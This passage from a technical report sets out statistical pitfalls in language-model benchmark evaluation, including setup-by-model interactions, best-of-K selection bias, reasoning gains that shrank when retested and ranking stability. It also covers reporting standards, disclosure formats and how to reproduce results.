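With this many questions, chance is very unlikely to explain either lead. Some of the pattern may come from formatting, since the harness marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter in it. For another model in the test, it found no letter in 31% of the step-by-step answers to biology questions. But formatting is part of the setup, and someone who saw only one column of the table would be wrong about which model leads in the other.

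An apparent interaction between model and evaluation setup can be due to chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared two harnesses on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 26.6% in both, while S1.1-7B fell from 22.2% to 17.7%, which doubled R1-Distill's lead. But each figure is an average of only three runs on 30 problems. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 5 points, as many did in the same paper, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 4.5-point fall could easily be chance.

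To check for an interaction, a team can test both models in two or more reasonable setups and calculate A's lead in each. If A leads clearly in all of them, the claim that A is better holds for those setups. If the lead changes sign, the team has to say which setup its claim applies to.

### The best of several attempts

Comparing two models in their best setups can also be unfair if one team tried more setups than the other. Suppose a team runs K equally good setups once each and reports the top score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score will on average be too high by the following amounts.

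| Setups tried | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of a single run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |

The run-to-run standard deviation for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified was typically 1.5 points. With that much noise, trying ten setups and reporting the best score adds about 2.3 points. An equally good model run once in one setup would appear to trail by that amount. If both models were tried in ten setups and had similar noise, the overstatements would roughly cancel.

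Rerunning the chosen setup and reporting only the new score removes this bias on the same items. The setup may still have an advantage because it happens to suit those items, so evaluators also keep some items out of the tuning.

Among ten equally good models on a leaderboard, the top scorer will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. A leaderboard of 16 models contains 120 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about six pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Evaluators who test many pairs therefore need a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, combines corrections for multiple testing with paired and clustered comparisons. All of its methods are decades old, according to its paper.

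A team can test the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from one model. If a team repeats this test many times and finds significant differences in much more than 5% of the tests, its standard errors are too small or something else changed between the samples.

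### Reasoning gains that shrank

Small benchmarks, unmatched setups and single runs were common in early work on training models to reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 reasoning models from that period. Across them, developers used at least eight evaluation frameworks, various temperatures, and between one and 64 answers per problem.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of these models in one harness on one type of GPU, with sampling settings tuned for each model. They ran each model ten times on the AIME competitions. One group of models was made by training R1-Distill-1.5B further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table shows how much five of them gained over the original model. The standard errors are calculated from the published standard deviations and apply only to these problems.

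| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (standard error) | Gain on AIME 2025 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. The retest confirmed DeepScaleR's gain on both years' AIME problems.

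The paper is probably too harsh on some of the others. It argues from its opening figure that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the original model's scores. But that range is for single runs, which have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. An average of ten runs has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so FastCuRL's gain is well beyond chance on these problems. The paper also treats the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting to the older problems. For FastCuRL the evidence of overfitting is weak, because its two gains differ by 2.9 points, which is about one standard error.

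The paper reports standard deviations of "5 to 15 percentage points" across seeds. The upper end of that range also fails the ceiling test from the previous section. With 30 independent problems, run-to-run noise can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15 is probably the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

Other gains remained large when retested. OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for the model it started from. On AIME 2025, the scores were 26.0% and 7.3%. Newer models have long since overtaken all these small ones, but the same caution still applies to any reported gain of a few points on a few dozen problems.

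### Whether rankings are more stable than scores

Hardt (2025) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks can rank models despite these problems. Accuracy on one dataset is a poor predictor of accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

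The best evidence that model rankings hold across datasets comes from image recognition. Models that did better on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark for years, also did better elsewhere. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the major model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

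We would expect this because harder questions or a stricter grader lower every model's score, and effects that the models share cancel in a comparison. For example, the overall order of the models stayed much the same after Terminal-Bench 2.0 was repaired, and also when Buran and Čadek allowed for extra variation between runs.

However, every design in the ImageNot experiment had the same training data, while language models differ widely in their training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that language-model benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to measure similar skills. The 2025 version of the paper connects this to how well each model's training prepared it for a given test. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed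 much better.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that needs no training data from the benchmark. Model rankings on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA differed before the method was applied and were more consistent afterwards. Rankings on GSM8K and a modified version of it already agreed beforehand.

So Hardt's argument holds best when models have had equal preparation. That makes the adjusted rankings useful to a developer choosing a model to train further. A customer who will use the model without further training needs the ranking of the released models, which is less stable.

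Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found substantial differences between rankings on different MMLU subjects. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on test inputs rewritten to change features such as length, style and language. On English data, the rankings before and after rewriting had an average Kendall's τ of 0.555, meaning about 78% of model pairs kept their order. Rankings from repeated rewrites of the same kind agreed more closely, so randomness in the rewriting wasn't the main cause of the changes.

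A ranking's stability also depends on the gaps between the models. Many neighbouring models can swap places while the list keeps its overall order. People usually want to compare neighbours, and most neighbours in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode test were too close to tell apart.

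## What to report so that others can reproduce the result

Most published scores lack the information needed for the calculations in the previous sections. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this minimum was only two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agents, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

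Many of these results came from leaderboards and converted logs, so some of the missing settings are probably recorded in appendices or code repositories that the collection doesn't include. The 96.5% is therefore better evidence of how little readers get alongside a score than of how little evaluators wrote down. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

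### What existing rules ask for

In the checklist submitted with each paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to name the factors of variability their error bars capture and to state whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. A bare "72 ± 5" therefore isn't enough. But authors choose which factors to measure, so they can report just five reruns of a single prompt if they make clear that this is what they measured.

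NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, covers more of the evaluation process. It is separate from NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST presented the 800-2 draft as voluntary guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST has probably not finalised it, since NAAIMES was still linking to the draft in July and NIST listed no final version among its announcements in early December.

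*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and not generalising beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results. It warns that evaluators' analysis may leave out factors, such as the prompt format, that can still make scores vary.

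Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes that warning and argues that evaluators should measure these factors, for example by rewording prompts, changing data formats and simulating faults such as failed requests. The Princeton researchers also want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

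NAAIMES gives the most detailed list of what to record. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. They should keep complete logs from both the tested model and the judge, and label each log so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. They should also note which settings they tried and discarded, and why, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

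NAAIMES recommends several attempts per item, to estimate how much the model's answers vary, and some measure of uncertainty with every result. It doesn't ask evaluators to measure how much the score changes between setups.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI carries more legal weight, because developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to NAAIMES's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Those general requirements don't specify how many runs or setups a developer has to test.

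None of the four clearly requires a team to measure configuration variance. NeurIPS and NAAIMES call for a description of what the team did, and NIST's voluntary draft mentions sensitivity analyses, which measure how much the score changes when a setting is changed. Others need a description to rerun the evaluation, but even a perfect description of one prompt doesn't show what another prompt would have scored.

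### Formats for sharing results

Teams can report this information in an existing format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared file format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, which originally came in 31 different formats.

Each record describes one evaluation run. It lists who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the metric means, including whether a higher score is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, answer and grade for every item, and for agents it can also hold the full log of tool calls. Each run has its own identifier, so the database can store repeated or conflicting results as separate records.

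The format accepts incomplete records, which allows old results to be included, but a valid record may lack information needed to rerun the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues' tool takes its run data from this database, so most of the gaps they counted are in such records.

Evaluators rarely have to fill in the fields by hand, because Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI. A team can also send a record to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The score then appears on the model's page with a link to the full record, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

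The format has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, but a team should also explain how it calculated them. The schema file on Hugging Face defines the standard error as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples, and a "method" field records whether the team used, for example, a formula or a bootstrap. A bootstrap can resample items, runs or configurations, and each choice gives a different standard error. The free-text field for additional details is a good place to state which of these the team resampled.

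### A form for the configuration and the design

The form below has three parts. The first describes the configuration, and a team fills it in once for each configuration it tested.

| Part of the configuration | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name, provider, numerical precision if known, and the dates of the first and last requests |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt, template and worked examples, and the required answer format |
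| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, and token limits per answer and per task |
| Harness | Name and commit (the identifier of the exact code version), tools, network access, and the rule for failed requests |
| Computing resources | Guaranteed memory and processors, the limit at which the system kills a task, and the number of tasks running at once |
| Time limits | Limits per command and per task, and how the harness grades unfinished work |
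| Grader | Version of the grading program, or the judge's exact version, settings, prompt and rubric |
| Items | Benchmark version, the identifiers of excluded items, the reason for each exclusion, and whether the team decided before seeing scores |

The memory and date rows each need two figures, though teams often give only one. Memory needs both a guaranteed amount and a kill limit because the way the system enforced them affected Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The dates matter because a provider can change a model without renaming it.

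If a judge writes new grading criteria in every run, as in LiveMCPBench, the team has no fixed rubric to publish. The team should save the criteria from each run and publish the prompt that produced them.

The second part covers the design of the experiment:

- The number of items, and how they are grouped if several share a passage or source.
- The number of runs of each configuration, and whether every run generated new answers and new grades.
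- The number of configurations, and whether the team drew them at random from a written list or picked them by hand.
- Everything the team held fixed across the configurations.
- How the team chose the setup behind the headline score, including how many setups it tried and on which items.

The last entry is easy to leave out because it describes work done before the final test. If a team says only that it used "a standard prompt", readers can't tell whether this was the first prompt it wrote or the best of ten, in which case luck has probably inflated the score. The team could remove this doubt by writing, "We tried ten prompts on 60 separate items, kept the best and then ran it on the test items."

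Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluation checklists place a heavy burden on the people who fill them in, duplicate work between teams, and have never been widely adopted. This is a strong objection to a form that someone completes from memory after the experiment. It applies less to this form, despite its length, because the harness already has nearly all the information for the first part when it starts a run and can write the configuration to a file automatically. A person only needs to add the reasons for choices, such as why the team excluded an item.

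### A table row, before and after

The third part of the form is the results: the mean, the run-to-run standard deviation, the spread across configurations, and an interval that names its estimand. The earlier example with 20 runs of four configurations shows how these fit in an ordinary table. Suppose that its benchmark has 310 items. A typical paper might report the 20 runs like this:

| Model | Accuracy |
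|---|---|
| Model X | 72.0 ± 4.8 |

*Caption: Accuracy on the benchmark (mean ± std over 20 runs).*

4.8 is the correct standard deviation of all 20 scores. But the caption doesn't indicate that the runs used four different setups, so readers will conclude that a rerun could easily score 5 points higher or lower. A very careful reader might notice that 310 independent items can produce at most 2.5 points of run-to-run noise at this score, but still couldn't work out what had varied.

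A better version needs three more columns and a longer caption:

| Model | Mean | Run-to-run SD | Configuration SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 63.8 to 80.2 |

*Caption: Accuracy (%) on all 310 items. We drew four configurations at random from our list of 60 combinations of prompt and harness, and ran each five times with new answers and grades. Their means were 70, 74, 66 and 78. The run-to-run SD (standard deviation) describes reruns of one configuration. The configuration SD describes differences between configurations, after subtracting run-to-run noise. The interval is for the average score across the listed configurations on these 310 items. The supplementary file gives the settings and item-level results.*

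Some teams will be reluctant to print the new interval because it is so wide, and they don't have to if their claim is narrower. A team that cares only about configuration B can report a mean of 74.0, a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.6 and a 95% interval from 72.0 to 76.0, as long as it says that the interval is for the average of repeated runs of B on these items. Printing that interval beside a claim about how good Model X is in general would be misleading.

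Naming the estimand takes some care, even for specialists. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That interval is for the model's average over all similar questions, but the post describes it as the range of scores to expect from a different set of them. The range for another set of 100 would be wider, roughly 73% to 93%, because that set would add its own sampling error.

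### Three levels of effort

Not every team can do 20 runs. The table shows three smaller plans for the same 310 items, for a configuration that scores about 72%. Each plan includes the one above it.

| Plan | Answers to generate | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 310 | "With this setup, the model gets 72% of questions like these right, give or take 5.0 points." |
| Five runs of the same setup | 1,550 | "Reruns of this setup average 72% on these exact questions, give or take 2.0 points." |
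| A small crossed pilot as well | 2,030 | "Between the two harnesses we tried, the average score differed by about 8 points on a sample of these questions." |

A single run is acceptable if the claim is about similar items in one setup. Five runs would narrow its interval only from ±5.0 to about ±4.2 points. However, the team can't estimate the run-to-run standard deviation from a single run. They know only that it should be below 2.5 points if the items are independent.

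Five runs provide that estimate and a much narrower interval for these exact items. They also show whether the model fails the same items each time. The Princeton researchers note that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this consistency. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can study those tasks and fix the cause, or avoid giving them to the agent. Neither remedy works if it fails different tasks in every run. Consistency may matter more than average accuracy to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, so the Princeton group's case for repeated runs is stronger than the small gain in precision suggests.

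The pilot in the table crosses two prompts with two harnesses and runs each combination twice on 60 randomly chosen items, which makes 480 answers. That costs about as much as one and a half full runs. On 60 items, a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Each harness appears in four of the eight runs, so the difference between the two harness averages has a standard error of

3.6 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 2.5 points.

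The pilot would therefore detect an 8-point difference between harnesses on these 60 items, but it could easily miss a 3-point difference. The uncertainty is somewhat larger for the full 310 items, because the sample may over- or under-represent the tasks that a harness helps with.

The pilot is too small to support a claim about "any reasonable setup", but it can rule out such a claim by showing that the score clearly depends on the harness. It can also show that the prompt hardly matters and that the next batch of runs should vary something else.

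The most serious objection to these practices is the amount of computing they require, especially for agents, where one run can take days. NAAIMES recognises that outside evaluators have limited budgets and calls it an open question which practices they should put first. The formulas in this report suggest an order. Every team should record the configuration and save item-level results, since both take almost no extra work. The next step depends on the claim. A team that compares two models in one setup gains most from repeated runs, while a team that wants to describe a model in general should test a second and third setup before repeating the first one ten times.

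### What others can calculate from item-level results

Any interval in a paper depends on the estimand its authors chose, and a reader may need an interval for a different one. The reader usually can't calculate that interval from a mean and a standard deviation, but can from a file with one line for each item in each run, if the file has the right columns.

| What a reader wants to know | Columns the file needs |
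|---|---|
| Run-to-run standard deviation, or an interval for these exact items | Item, run, score |
| Interval for similar items | Item, run, score |
| The same interval when items share passages or sources | Also the group each item belongs to |
| Configuration variance | Also the configuration |
| Whether this model beats one that another team tested | Item identifiers that both teams use |
| The score after removing faulty items | Item identifiers, and a list of the faulty items |
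| Whether scores drifted during the test | Also the time of each request |

For the 20-run example, the file would have 6,200 lines and be smaller than most photographs. Readers could also use it to correct mistakes, such as the one Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues made when they counted repeated runs as extra problems in calculating their intervals.

The file of item-level results remains useful for later comparisons. If a team tests a new model in the same setup next year, it can use the file to make a paired comparison, which is more precise than the unpaired comparison it could make from last year's total alone.

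To check the grading, other teams need more than the scores. They need the *transcripts*, the full text of what the model wrote and did. NIST's draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers searched transcripts from the customer-service test τ-bench for broken rules and found that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which an accuracy score wouldn't reveal. Later teams can also use transcripts to grade the same answers with a better judge.

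### Keeping disclosures readable

Few people will read 6,200 lines of results or a full list of settings. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and all the policy specialists said people in their field need clear conclusions because they have little time for technical detail. A short disclosure may be better for them than a long one that doesn't mention the main limitation until page 40.

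The usual approach is to publish the same record at several levels of detail. Reuel and colleagues' tool opens with a plain summary and has an optional research view. The research view lists the missing settings by name, while the summary states that nobody documented how the model was prompted during testing. Interviewees liked the tool, and one said it saved a great deal of time. This is only mild evidence, since Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether the tool helps people understand results better.

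Three levels of reporting are enough for a paper. The table row and its caption give the result and what it covers, an appendix holds the form, and a data file contains the item-level results. The caption must name the estimand and the source of the spread, because most readers will see the caption and an explanation in the appendix won't help someone who copies "72.0 ± 4.8" into a slide.

### Private items

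Some teams can't publish their benchmark items. Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on it, by accident or on purpose, and then its scores no longer measure how a model handles new questions. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators hold back part of each benchmark. A much higher score on the public part than on the private part suggests that the model saw the public items in training. ISED warns that holding back a small part gives little protection, because developers can use the released items to generate similar ones for training. How much to hold back is still in dispute.

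Other items are dangerous in themselves, such as detailed questions about making weapons. For these, ISED recommends describing how the team built and checked the dataset, perhaps with a few invented examples. The team can give more detail to governments or other trusted bodies, and tell the model's developer about specific weaknesses.

A team that keeps its questions secret can still publish its results by replacing each question with an arbitrary code and releasing the codes, groups and scores. Readers can then calculate nearly everything in the table above, including the intervals and paired comparisons with any model tested on the same coded questions. They can't judge whether the questions are good or the grades correct, so independent reviewers with access to the questions should check those. The team can also publish a *hash* of the question file, a short string calculated from its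 contents. If someone later changes a question, the file's hash will no longer match the published one.

### Closed models that change or disappear

If a company updates or withdraws a model that it runs on its own servers, others can no longer rerun the evaluation exactly, even with full documentation. With the saved transcripts, they can still regrade the old answers, look for faults and recalculate every interval.

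A team can also check whether the service changed during testing by running a fixed sample of items at the start and end. A difference larger than run-to-run noise would suggest that it did. As a related check before the main test, NAAIMES recommends comparing a small sample of results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

Testing one open-weight model in the same harness also helps, because its weights will still be available after the closed model is retired. If a later team runs the open model with the published configuration and gets a score in the expected range, the team has probably rebuilt the harness correctly. It can then test a new closed model in that harness and compare the result with the old closed model's score, although it can't confirm the old score.

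### Exact reruns and new setups

Another team can try to reproduce a result in two ways, and the result can pass one test and fail the other. The team can rerun the published configuration and check whether it gets the same score, or build its own reasonable setup and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

The original paper should state how close the score from an exact rerun should be to its own. Configuration B in the example averaged 74.0 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6. By the prediction formula from the section on repeated runs, a single new run should fall within 4.8 points of that average, and the average of five new runs within 2.8. If a rerun scores 66, something in the configuration probably differs, and the team can check the items on the form.

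A successful rerun shows that the record is complete, but the score can still be wrong, because a faulty grader will make the same mistakes in another laboratory.

A different evaluation setup can produce a very different score even when no one has made a mistake. Batzner and colleagues describe two reported MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the evaluators used different harnesses. Each team could probably have reproduced its own score by rerunning its test, and Batzner and colleagues' database accepts both as valid records.

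How much disagreement to expect depends on the configuration variance. In the 20-run example, the 95% prediction interval for the mean of a fifth configuration, again over five runs, is

72 ± 3.18 × √(26.7 × (1 + 1/4)) = 72 ± 18 points.

So if another team built its own setup and scored 60%, that wouldn't contradict the original result. The range is wide mainly because four configurations give a poor estimate of the spread between configuration means. With ten configurations and the same spread, the range would be 72 ± 12 points.

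Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 items, where a single run can have a standard deviation of 7 points, two runs of an identical setup would differ by more than 5 points about 60% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, but nobody can tell which ones unless the organisations report how much their own reruns vary.

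Many conclusions are about the difference between two models, so the second test should use that difference. Suppose a paper reports 72% for model A and 68% for model B, and a team with a different harness gets 61% and 57%. The team has matched neither score but has reproduced A's 4-point lead. If it had instead gotten 72% for A and 75% for B, it would have matched A's score but contradicted the paper's main claim.
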